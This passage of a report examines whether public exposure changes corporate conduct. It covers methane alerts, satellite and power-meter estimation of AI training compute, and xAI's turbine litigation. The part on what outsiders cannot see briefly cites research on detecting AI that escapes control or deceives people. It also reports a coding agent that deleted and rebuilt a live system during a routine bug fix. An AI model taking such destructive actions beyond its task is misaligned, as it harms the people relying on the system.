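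UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) describes how the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) finds emissions. Satellites with a wide view identify regions with unusually high emissions, and others with sharper images trace the gas to a particular site. Software trained on thousands of earlier plumes flags likely new ones, and human analysts check them. MARS used 17 satellites for its alerts in 2025, so it could continue when one of them, MethaneSAT, failed that summer. The satellites miss emissions below about 100 kilograms of methane an hour, much as satellite searches for data centers may miss small ones.

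UNEP then notifies a government contact, and also the operator if it belongs to UNEP's voluntary reporting partnership for oil and gas companies. It aims to do this within 15 days of the satellite observation. The contact is supposed to find out what happened, get the operator to fix it if possible, and report back. UNEP publishes the alerts online, along with whether anyone replied and whether the emissions stopped.

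At first, UNEP sent an alert for each methane plume, so one leaking pipe could produce many alerts. In 2025 it began grouping the plumes by source, which made it easier for officials to see which sites leaked repeatedly. In 2026 it extended the alerts to coal mines and landfills and published a list of the world's 50 largest sources, as New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026) reported.

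### Who answered, and what they fixed

Most alerts go unanswered. The table combines figures from UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen* (2024), its 2025 report and its June press release (UNEP, 2026). The last row comes from Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026).

| Date | Alerts since launch | Share answered | Confirmed reductions since launch |
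|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | over 1,200 | just over 1% | 6 |
| Late 2025 | over 3,500 | just over 12% | 25 |
| June 2026 | over 5,000 | 13% | over 40 |
| November 2026 | – | – | 46, in 13 countries |

The share of UNEP alerts that drew a reply rose about twelvefold in a year and then hardly changed. UNEP attributes the rise partly to its own efforts to recruit contacts and keep in touch with them. Some of the rise may also come from a change in counting. The 2024 figure counted replies about individual plumes. According to New Energy World, the rate is now the share of sources that drew a reply, out of all those UNEP sent alerts about over the past twelve months. If a pipe produces ten plumes and the operator replies about one, the old method gives 10 percent and the new one gives 100 percent.

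UNEP counts a response when someone sends back detailed information about the event, which is only disclosure on the response scale. Confirmed fixes are rarer. By early 2026, MARS had sent alerts about more than 1,500 oil and gas sources, received feedback on more than 170 (about 11 percent) and confirmed lasting fixes at nearly 25 (fewer than 2 percent), according to *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026).

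Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, who work on MARS, think these numbers make operators look more negligent than they are. Judging by operators' feedback, most of the plumes came from short, permitted events that left nothing to repair, such as planned maintenance or emergency releases. Other operators had made temporary fixes or had started on expensive ones that would take months or years. But this describes only the operators who replied, and the others may well be worse.

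Some of the repairs were substantial. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a decades-old leak that did as much short-term harm to the climate each year as half a million cars. In Turkmenistan, the state company Turkmengaz repaired two leaking pipelines on 24 June 2025, two days after satellites detected the leaks, although MARS had sent an alert about one of them the previous October. An operator in Argentina redesigned burners that kept going out because the gas contained too much carbon dioxide.

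Some other reductions probably had little to do with MARS. UNEP's 2025 report lists among its successes a gas flare in Libya that strong winds blew out in June 2025. The operator relit it after about four hours. MARS warnings can take up to 15 days, so one is very unlikely to have prompted the operator to act. UNEP says that MARS "facilitated or verified" the reductions it counts. Verifying a repair is useful, but the 46 cases therefore include some that would have happened anyway.

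Response rates to UN methane alerts vary widely between countries. Yemen, Argentina and Oman answered all or nearly all of their alerts in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings*, while the campaign group Earthworks cites a UNEP figure of 2 percent for the United States. These figures count against the idea that private companies are especially sensitive to exposure. The American oil industry consists mostly of private companies with investors and reputations to protect, and the United States had nominated an official contact. Several of the governments that reliably answer alerts own much of their country's oil industry, so their officials can tell the operator directly to investigate.

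In *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, urges all countries to give their contact person the same kind of clear legal authority to make operators reply and carry out repairs. It also proposes deadlines for the whole process, from 30 days for the largest and most persistent leaks to 90 days for the least urgent. UNEP wants countries to answer 80 percent of alerts by 2030, and ten had reached that level by June 2026.

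### Why the measured effects may be too large

Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a clear effect than one that finds none. This can exaggerate the average published result even if every researcher is honest. Suppose publicity reduces violations by 10 percent, and a typical study has a standard error (its usual margin of chance error) of 10 percentage points. An estimate then has to be about 20 percent to be statistically significant. If journals printed only significant results, every published estimate of a reduction would be at least about twice the true one. There is no particular reason to think this happened with the three studies above, and the Chinese experiment and OSHA's cutoff both protect well against other kinds of error, but people cite these studies because they found an effect.

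Researchers also choose cases where an effect should be easy to see. Kreitmeir and colleagues chose murders because they are plainly illegal and have exact dates, and describe these cases as an upper bound for detecting reputational damage from human rights scandals. The earlier research they review is much more mixed. When a company harms people who are not its customers or suppliers, its market value usually falls little or not at all beyond the expected fines, and it may even rise on news that the company has bribed foreign officials.

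Johnson's study began when the policy was new, and employers may have taken more notice of the first press releases than they would of later ones. Reported violations can also fall because firms that fear scrutiny disclose less. UNEP counts the successes of the methane alert system, but it also runs the system and raises money for it, so it has an interest in reporting success.

### What made companies respond

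Exposure worked best where a company had broken a clear legal standard. OSHA's press releases named employers it had already fined, and the Chinese complaints were about firms that had exceeded emissions limits. In the methane cases, many operators could reply that they had permission for the release, which ended the matter.

The possibility that a regulator might act made a difference in all of these cases except mining. Chinese firms cleaned up when a complaint was public enough to worry the officials who supervised them. Operators respond to methane alerts mainly where someone in government follows up with them. Workers could have a similar effect, as they did in the American study, if they had a union or some other way to put pressure on the company.

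A well-known brand seems to matter less than one might expect. Earlier research found strong market reactions when consumer brands misbehaved, but copper mining companies, which few people could name, also lost money and contracts. They were vulnerable because the press named them and their business customers cared. American oil companies have well-known brands but have answered few methane alerts.

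The last condition is that the problem is cheap to fix. IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* estimates that existing technology could prevent nearly 85 million tonnes of methane emissions from fossil fuels a year. Preventing more than 35 million tonnes of this would cost nothing overall, because companies could sell or use the gas they saved. For leaks like these, V, the value of carrying on, is zero or negative, so any harm from exposure should be enough to change an operator's mind. Since so few alerts get an answer, many operators are probably not making this comparison. They may not have received the warning, may lack the equipment or staff to deal with it, or may have more urgent things to do.

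None of the improvements in these studies required a company to give up its main business. An employer can put a guard on a machine and keep the factory open, a Chinese manufacturer can usually clean its exhaust gases and keep making the same product, and an oil company that repairs a leaking pipeline has more gas to sell. The studies didn't test whether exposure could make a company give up its main product, in which case V would be far higher. For an AI company, publishing an overdue safety test is comparable to repairing a leak, while cancelling the training run for its next flagship model would be more like shutting down an oil field.

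## How much of AI computing and training can outsiders see?

Publicity can put pressure on a training run only if someone outside the company knows the run exists. Outsiders know a lot about the buildings that hold AI chips and much less about what the chips are doing. The best public record of the buildings is the Frontier Data Centers Hub, an open database run by the nonprofit Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers opened with 13 American sites, which had about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By December 2026 it covered 99 sites, some of them in other countries. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval may be so wide because the share is calculated from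 two estimates, the compute at known sites and the total AI compute in use, which is estimated from chip sales.

### Finding a data center

The search usually starts with written sources such as news stories, company announcements or social media posts. For example, Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon was building data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, but had no address. They looked through satellite images of the county on Google Earth, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and found that the buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Some finds are accidental. While looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio, the analysts came across an Amazon data center and a Microsoft one.

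From above, a data center looks a lot like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI identifies data centers by the combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the building, and a nearby electrical substation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

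Cooling is the most useful of these clues. A modern rack of AI servers uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Almost all of that power turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is too big to fit indoors. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team often has little direct information about a site's power use but can estimate it from the cooling.

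The analysts then look for air quality permits. An American data center normally needs one for its backup diesel generators, which pollute the air, and many local governments put these permits online. A permit may list the number and size of the generators, the owner and the buildings planned. Permits are one of the few good sources on what a site will look like in two years, but plans change, and some local governments don't publish them.

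Satellite images taken over months or years show when workers clear the land, put on the roofs and install the cooling, and can suggest when a building has started running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia this way. In March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers, but with no water vapour above them and a crane still over the building, the analysts judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. By 12 May, cars were parked outside and the fans had the coloured smears that moving blades leave in satellite images, so the analysts counted the building as operational. When another building started up in August, they raised their estimate for the whole site to 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit used to compare sites with different chips.

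In its study, the Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful about observing sites that are already running. It says ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but much less useful once a site is finished, since parked cars only show that staff are probably there. Moving fans are better evidence, but they show only that the cooling is on, not how hard the chips are working.

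### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates how much heat a cooling unit can remove from its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans. The analysts worked out the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computers and their network can use. The overhead exists because the cooling also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting. The analysts multiply IT power by another factor to get the facility's total power, normally 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for others.

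One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Epoch AI's model puts their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit for the site implies almost exactly the same capacity.

The next step is to work out the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

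The overheads cover everything that draws power apart from the AI chips, such as ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. With Nvidia's GB200 servers, they raise the power needed to 1.74 times what the AI chips use alone. If nobody has disclosed which chips are inside, the analysts assume the owner installed whatever it had bought about three months earlier.

The assumption about which chips a site uses matters a lot, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Dividing Epoch AI's power estimates by its compute estimates gives about 210 megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, which uses Huawei chips. The figure is 123 at Colossus 1, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, with a mix of Nvidia chips, and about 84 at the newer Colossus 2. Someone who measured a site's power perfectly but assumed the wrong chips could therefore misestimate its compute by a factor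 of two.

Epoch AI estimates a data center's cost by assuming $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities.

### How far off the estimates may be

Based on manufacturers' specifications, a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate from Epoch AI's model. The errors have been smaller where the analysts had another figure to compare with, such as a known number of chips, with the model's estimates falling between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. The analysts think an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

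The 77 to 118 percent range probably makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is. According to a footnote in the methodology, the largest error was higher at first, and the analysts then tuned the model using the same reference data. A model usually fits the cases it was tuned on better than new ones.

Misidentifying equipment can lead to much bigger errors. The analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They realised this was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an error that produced a believable number would have been harder to catch.

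The best protection against error is to have several sources. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI. The estimates were based on company reports, cooling equipment and the number of chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. Few sites are this well documented.

### A 300-megawatt site

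Suppose an analyst finds a site with twelve cooling towers like the ones in Omaha. At 30 megawatts each, they can remove 360 megawatts of heat. With a cooling overhead of 1.2, the site can support 300 megawatts of IT power. If it uses H100 chips and needs about 130 megawatts for every 100,000 of them, close to the figure for Colossus 1, it holds roughly 230,000 chips. By Epoch AI's rule, it would have cost about $11.4 billion.

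The analyst can now work out how large a training run the site could support. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the peak speed of 100,000 H100s as 99 exaFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. Chips never reach their peak speed for long, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose they average 40 percent of it (their utilisation) for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

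230,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 33 times the 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP that SemiAnalysis gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It is also somewhat more than the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP implied for xAI's Grok 4 in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which describes Grok 4 as the largest training run up to then.

If the estimate of cooling capacity is off by a factor of two, the estimate of training compute is too. If each tower can remove only 15 megawatts of heat, the site has about 115,000 chips and the run uses 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas at 60 megawatts per tower it has 460,000 chips and the run uses 1.4 × 10²⁷. The larger run would exceed the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in two of the proposed international agreements compared by Koopmanschap and Barten, while the smaller run would use about a third of that limit.

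The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Size of the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Original example | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Cooling capacity is half the estimate | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cooling capacity is twice the estimate | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Chips use 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Run lasts 180 days | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| A quarter of the chips work on the run | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
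| The whole site serves customers | 0 |

An analyst can reduce the cooling error with better images or a permit, but can't tell from outside the building how long a training run lasts, what arithmetic it uses or how many of the chips work on it. Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, so the figure in the original example may well be too low. The most serious problem, in the last row, is that the site might not be training anything.

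### The sites that are missing

If the database covers 46 percent of AI compute, it misses more than half. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and has mostly left out those that opened before 2024. It says many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to measure because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, though one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

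Small sites are hard to find because their cooling looks ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site that size needs large cooling towers, which only 3 percent of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt limit for reliable satellite detection is based on one test, in which Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centers missed all four sites below that size. Four sites is a very small sample, but the result is what one would expect given the cooling equipment that small sites use.

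The missing 54 percent matters less for the largest training runs, because a developer would have to use 23 sites of 10,000 chips to match the 300-megawatt example, and each site would need its own permits, builders and electricity contract. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million AI chips worldwide may have no traceable owner, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That is more than four times the number of chips in the example, but nobody has shown that these chips are in one place or that anyone is hiding them.

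### Whose work is it?

Outsiders can find a data center without learning who uses it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of the chips at that site, but in May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of the site's compute. Outsiders learned from the agreement that the use of one of the world's larger AI data centers had passed to a competitor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users for a second site, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, and outsiders cannot tell from a photograph of the roof how the three divide it.

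Epoch AI says developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic often keep secret which data centers they rent. It has also found that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. An analyst who finds a new 300-megawatt site therefore cannot assume that a leading developer will train a model there.

Power capacity also doesn't show how much computing a site is doing. Epoch AI says AI data centers typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

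### Recognising training by its rhythm

Someone with a power meter at a data centre could probably tell whether it is training AI models or serving customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a way to do this by measuring only the electricity entering the building.

Large training runs repeat a cycle roughly once a second. Thousands of chips process a batch of data, then exchange their results to update the model together. Processing takes a lot of power and the exchange takes less, so the run's power use drops by about 30 percent during each exchange. Chips that answer customers' requests have no such common rhythm, because the mix of requests changes all the time.

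The rhythm of a real training run varies because all the chips have to wait for the slowest one. An overheating chip or a congested network link slows the whole run for seconds or hours. This is a problem for simple detectors, which look for a signal at one fixed frequency. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, where the signal also drifts.

Their detector cuts five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. For each piece, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency, compared with the typical level in that piece. It then looks for the best path through all 36 pieces, using the score

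V = (S − J) ÷ 36

where S is the total strength of the signal along the path, on a logarithmic scale, and J is the number of steps by which the path moves up or down in frequency. A path can follow a drifting rhythm, but it loses points for every move, so one that jumps between random peaks scores badly. If V is above a threshold, the detector reports training. In one example without a large training run, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

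The researchers set the threshold to give false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows without a large training run. The detector found at least 96 percent of the training runs whose operators were not trying to hide them, even when the rhythm drifted a lot, and all of them when the drift was moderate. The better of two simpler detectors found 98 percent of perfectly steady runs, but only 23 percent of those with moderate drift.

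At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. For longer runs, the researchers therefore combine evidence from many windows and use a much stricter threshold, which produces a false alarm in about one in a thousand day-long runs. When operators tried to hide their training, some runs escaped detection, but in most cases hiding failed, was costly, or both.

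All of these figures come from simulated power readings, which Kimpson and colleagues generated with a computer model because companies don't publish detailed power measurements from large sites. The half of the model that represents training is based on published descriptions of how chips and data centers behave. The researchers devised the half that represents serving customers themselves, and they have not checked it against real measurements. If a real site's ordinary work is more rhythmic than they assumed, there will be more false alarms. They plan to repeat the study with many real chips and an outside meter.

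Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip to make 930 recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They could tell training, serving and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy, including for models their detector had not seen before. This supports the idea that training leaves a recognisable trace. But their probe took ten million readings a second right next to the chip, while a meter at the edge of a site would record the combined power draw of thousands of chips.

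Even a perfect detector would find only a rhythm, and other work can produce a similar one, such as a large batch of questions that a company runs through a model all at once. The method also does not show how big a training run is. If a site is allowed to do small training runs, the meter may pick those up too, and its readings do not show which run a signal comes from.

The main obstacle for open-source analysts is that the meter has to be at the site. It must take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection falls to 33 percent. Monthly utility bills and daily satellite passes are therefore too infrequent to be useful. Kimpson and colleagues assume that an inspector installs and owns the meter and that the company cannot tamper with it. An inspector with a legal right to enter could use this method, but a researcher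 working from public sources would need the company's permission.

### What nobody outside can see

Even if the company agreed to a meter and it showed a large training run, outsiders would still not know what the model was for. A run meant to produce a better office assistant could use the same chips for the same number of days as a run meant to produce a model better at hacking.

Outsiders would not know how the company was training the model either. The meter records only electricity, so it cannot show whether the model is being trained on books, computer code or the output of another company's model. Pictures of a data center would not have revealed Anthropic's book scanning.

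Safety tests are just as hard to see. Skipping a test for dangerous abilities reduces a company's compute use only slightly, and nobody could detect that difference from a site's total power use. Outsiders can read any results a company publishes, but they have to trust that it ran the tests it describes.

Models that a company uses only internally are harder to study than public ones. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined whether open sources could help detect AI systems that escape human control. They rate conversations published by users as one of the best sources, because these sometimes show a model deceiving people or ignoring instructions. Such evidence is available only if a model's users are free to publish their conversations. If only employees can use the model, outsiders depend on them to report what they see.

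Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources can complement inside information but not replace it. Many of the most revealing records, such as internal logs of what a model did, belong to the companies. They mention an incident in December 2025 in which an Amazon coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. Overhead images of the data center would not have shown anything unusual that day.

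Finally, a company can split one training run across several sites. Epoch AI has analyzed a hypothetical run that would use ten gigawatts and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. The largest site in its database, Colossus 2, has about 1.2 gigawatts of IT power, so the run would need at least eight sites of that size. Analysts might find every site and add up the capacity correctly, but still not know whether the sites were training the same model.

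### Why a missile silo is easier to read

Someone who finds a missile silo knows what it is for, which is why pictures of China's silo fields made news immediately. An enrichment plant is a little harder to identify, as the early confusion over Natanz showed, but once analysts know the type of plant, it has only a few possible uses.

A data center can do almost any kind of computing, and it can switch from one job to another without construction, as Colossus 1 did when it changed hands. Someone might notice if a government turned a car factory into an enrichment plant, because it would have to bring in centrifuges and specialised power equipment. A company can switch a data center from serving customers to training a model just by running different software.

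Enrichment plants can be ambiguous too, because a satellite cannot measure whether the uranium inside is enriched enough for a bomb. Inspectors have to go in and take samples. A power meter at a data center would similarly help inspectors detect training runs. That is an easier task, but they would learn less from it, because training is normal and usually legal, while highly enriched uranium is useful for a bomb.

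### Companies that advertise

While states usually hide their weapons programs, AI companies often announce their data centers before building them. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, announced plans for Hyperion, a one-gigawatt site that would cover almost the area of Manhattan. The same month, Tom's Hardware reported that Elon Musk had said 230,000 chips were already training Grok and had set a target of the equivalent of 50 million H100 chips within five years.

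Companies have good reasons to publicize their very large sites. Compute is expensive, and a company that appears to have more of it than its competitors may find it easier to attract investors, customers and staff. In terms of the condition p × C > V, the probability that outsiders will learn about a very large site (p) is close to one, but the cost to the company if they do (C) is often zero or negative. A satellite image of a site the company has already publicized therefore gives it no reason to change its behavior.

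Outsiders can use the images to check the boasts. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from earlier that month, which showed unfinished foundations. The steel was not nearly complete until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But it had also first said that the site would open by the third quarter of 2025, and it later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

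Epoch AI depends partly on what companies tell the public. It used Musk's posts to help estimate how many chips were running at Colossus 2, and a report by the builder Crusoe for the number at Abilene. If companies became more secretive, analysts could still count cooling fans, but they would have to guess more often which chips were inside and who was using them.

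## What has exposing AI data centers changed?

Elon Musk's company xAI advertised Colossus 1, its data center in South Memphis, Tennessee, as the world's largest AI supercomputer, but was less open about how it powered the site. xAI began building in the spring of 2024 and brought in gas turbines to generate electricity instead of waiting for grid power. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, and the site is next to historically Black neighborhoods.

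In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, published aerial photographs of about 35 turbines at the site, though xAI had applied for permits for only 15. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were switched on, but thermal images that the law center released in April showed 33 giving off heat. A running turbine is far hotter than an idle one, so thermal images can show which machines are in use, which ordinary pictures of a data center seldom do.

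The pictures settled the facts, but whether xAI had broken a rule remained in dispute. According to *A different set of rules*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long required permits for such turbines, but county officials maintained that these ones didn't need any. In July 2025, after local protests, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, and xAI removed the others. On the response scale, the permit counts as legal regularisation and the removals as partial change. The photographs may have had little to do with the removals, because the site had also got more power from the grid that year and xAI had always called the extra turbines temporary.

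### The same practice in Mississippi

By then xAI was preparing a second data center in Memphis, Colossus 2, with a power site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. This time it had a regulator's approval before it started. On 29 July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency wrote that turbines on trailers counted as "mobile sources" and needed no air permit if each stayed for twelve months or less. The first turbines arrived three days later. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), the state's later agreement with xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech, describes the letter.

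Krystal Polk, who lived across the street from the power site, told Floodlight she did not know xAI was coming until black fences went up. By early 2026, Southaven residents had been complaining about the noise and pollution for months.

On 15 January 2026, the EPA repeated in a new rule that such turbines need permits. It wrote that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". Nearly two weeks later, Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over Southaven and found 15 unpermitted turbines running. xAI did not answer Floodlight's questions, which counts as silence on the response scale. Mississippi's agency replied that the EPA's rule left the decision to the states. The EPA declined to discuss the turbines and referred Floodlight to the local authorities.

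xAI then added turbines faster than before. The *Agreed Order* contains an inventory with the arrival date and expected output of every machine, and the table adds these up. The last row combines the inventory with a count by Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, and assumes that the 11 turbines xAI removed were the 11 due to retire that month.

| Date | What had just happened | Temporary turbines on site | Expected output (megawatts) |
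|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | xAI's first month in Southaven | 18 | 364 |
| 15 January 2026 | The EPA said such turbines need permits | 27 | 505 |
| 14 April 2026 | The NAACP sued | 37 | 805 |
| 15 July 2026 | The last turbines arrived | 69 | 1,702 |
| 31 August 2026 | xAI had removed 11 | 58 | about 1,430 |

Output more than tripled in the six months after the EPA's statement. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) gives a slightly higher peak of 1,775 megawatts, which matches the manufacturers' ratings, and compares it to the needs of more than 1.4 million homes. The turbines did not all run at once, so these figures are upper limits on what the site generated.

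Outsiders had trouble keeping track of how many turbines xAI had. When the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April, it counted at least 27 in its complaint, but the inventory lists 37 by that day. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a new total that came from regulators' emails, not a drone. Even the regulator was behind at times. Rozier (2026) writes in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that xAI added machines without telling the state in advance, and that the state said xAI didn't have to. When Rozier's newsroom asked whether there was any limit on the number, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation".

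### What the state got in return

In March 2026, after about seven months of work on the application, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines with strict emission limits. On 30 July, the state and MZX Tech signed the *Agreed Order*, which declares that the temporary turbines had not broken the state's permit rules and would not break them as long as the company met certain conditions.

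The conditions do restrict xAI somewhat. It had to stop bringing in temporary turbines after 15 July, retire each one by a set date, test emissions from the 14 cleanest machines and report to the state every two weeks. But the last two turbines arrived on 15 July, before the ban on new ones took effect. The state also let 13 turbines run past the twelve-month limit that the exemption had depended on, three of them by five months, because parts for the permanent plant were late.

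Going by their retirement dates, 42 of the turbines can stay until some time between late March and mid-July 2027. These are the same 42 that xAI installed after the EPA's statement. None has the catalytic controls fitted to the 14 cleanest turbines. They use purified water instead, which generally removes less of the nitrogen oxides. So the turbines xAI added after the site became notorious were, on the whole, dirtier than the ones Floodlight filmed.

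The order is a clear case of legal regularisation. It also includes partial change, since xAI agreed to a timetable for removing the turbines and had removed the first 11 by the end of August, apparently on schedule. xAI said it was removing them as it brought permanent power online and was spending millions of dollars on sound walls and quieter equipment. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the order would allow illegal pollution for another year.

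### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, lets private citizens sue a polluter when regulators don't act. They must first give 60 days' notice, which gives the polluter a chance to comply. The NAACP (2026) gave xAI notice on 13 February. xAI installed ten more turbines during the notice period, and the NAACP sued when it ended on 14 April.

The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits and pollution controls, and to fine the company for each day of violation. In May, it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines during the case. "Rather than stop, they've added more turbines," said Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, one of the legal groups representing the NAACP, in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*.

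The US government then took xAI's side. In June 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* asked the court to let the government join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss the case. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, wrote to the court in support, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, also backed the motion in July, according to Kanu and Wittenberg's *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (2026). Six months earlier, the EPA had said that turbines like xAI's needed permits.

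The government argued that the power to enforce federal law belongs only to the executive branch and includes the right not to enforce it. It also argued that the armed forces needed Grok, xAI's model. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that keeping Grok running is "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley said that Grok had helped American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran.

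xAI made the same argument to a federal appeals court on 12 October. Its brief, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), says that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations". If the judge stopped the turbines, the company wrote, Grok "would effectively cease to function", and xAI would lose billions of dollars. It added that the Southaven site also supports Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. On the pollution itself, xAI said that the area met federal air standards and that its monitoring and modelling showed no violations.

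xAI made these claims while trying to avoid an injunction, so it had a strong incentive to make the consequences sound as bad as possible. The claims are also unusual, because many firms would rather not advertise that their chatbot helps choose bombing targets. xAI evidently thought it would do better in court as a military supplier than as the owner of an ordinary data center.

Judge Debra Brown ruled against the government on 19 October. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) reports that she let the government join the case but found nothing in the Clean Air Act that would let it end a citizen's lawsuit on its own. According to Moltzen, Brown explained that officials can block such a suit only by bringing their own case and pursuing it diligently, which the EPA had not done. She called the national security argument irrelevant to the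 motion. The appeals court had already refused to pause the proceedings.

Four days later, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same case, asking Brown to declare that the government could end the suit after all. On 30 October, Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss it. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the court confirmed the NAACP's right to sue. (SpaceX had bought xAI earlier in the year.) More importantly for the turbines, Brown ruled that they are not exempt from permits as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Brown accepted that Mississippi had "fairly notified" xAI of its contrary view, but held that this did not bind a federal court.

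The ruling removes xAI's main defence but is not a final judgment that the company broke the law. On 22 November, Earthjustice's page on the case, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, listed no decision on the injunction and nothing newer than the 30 October ruling.

### Why xAI carried on

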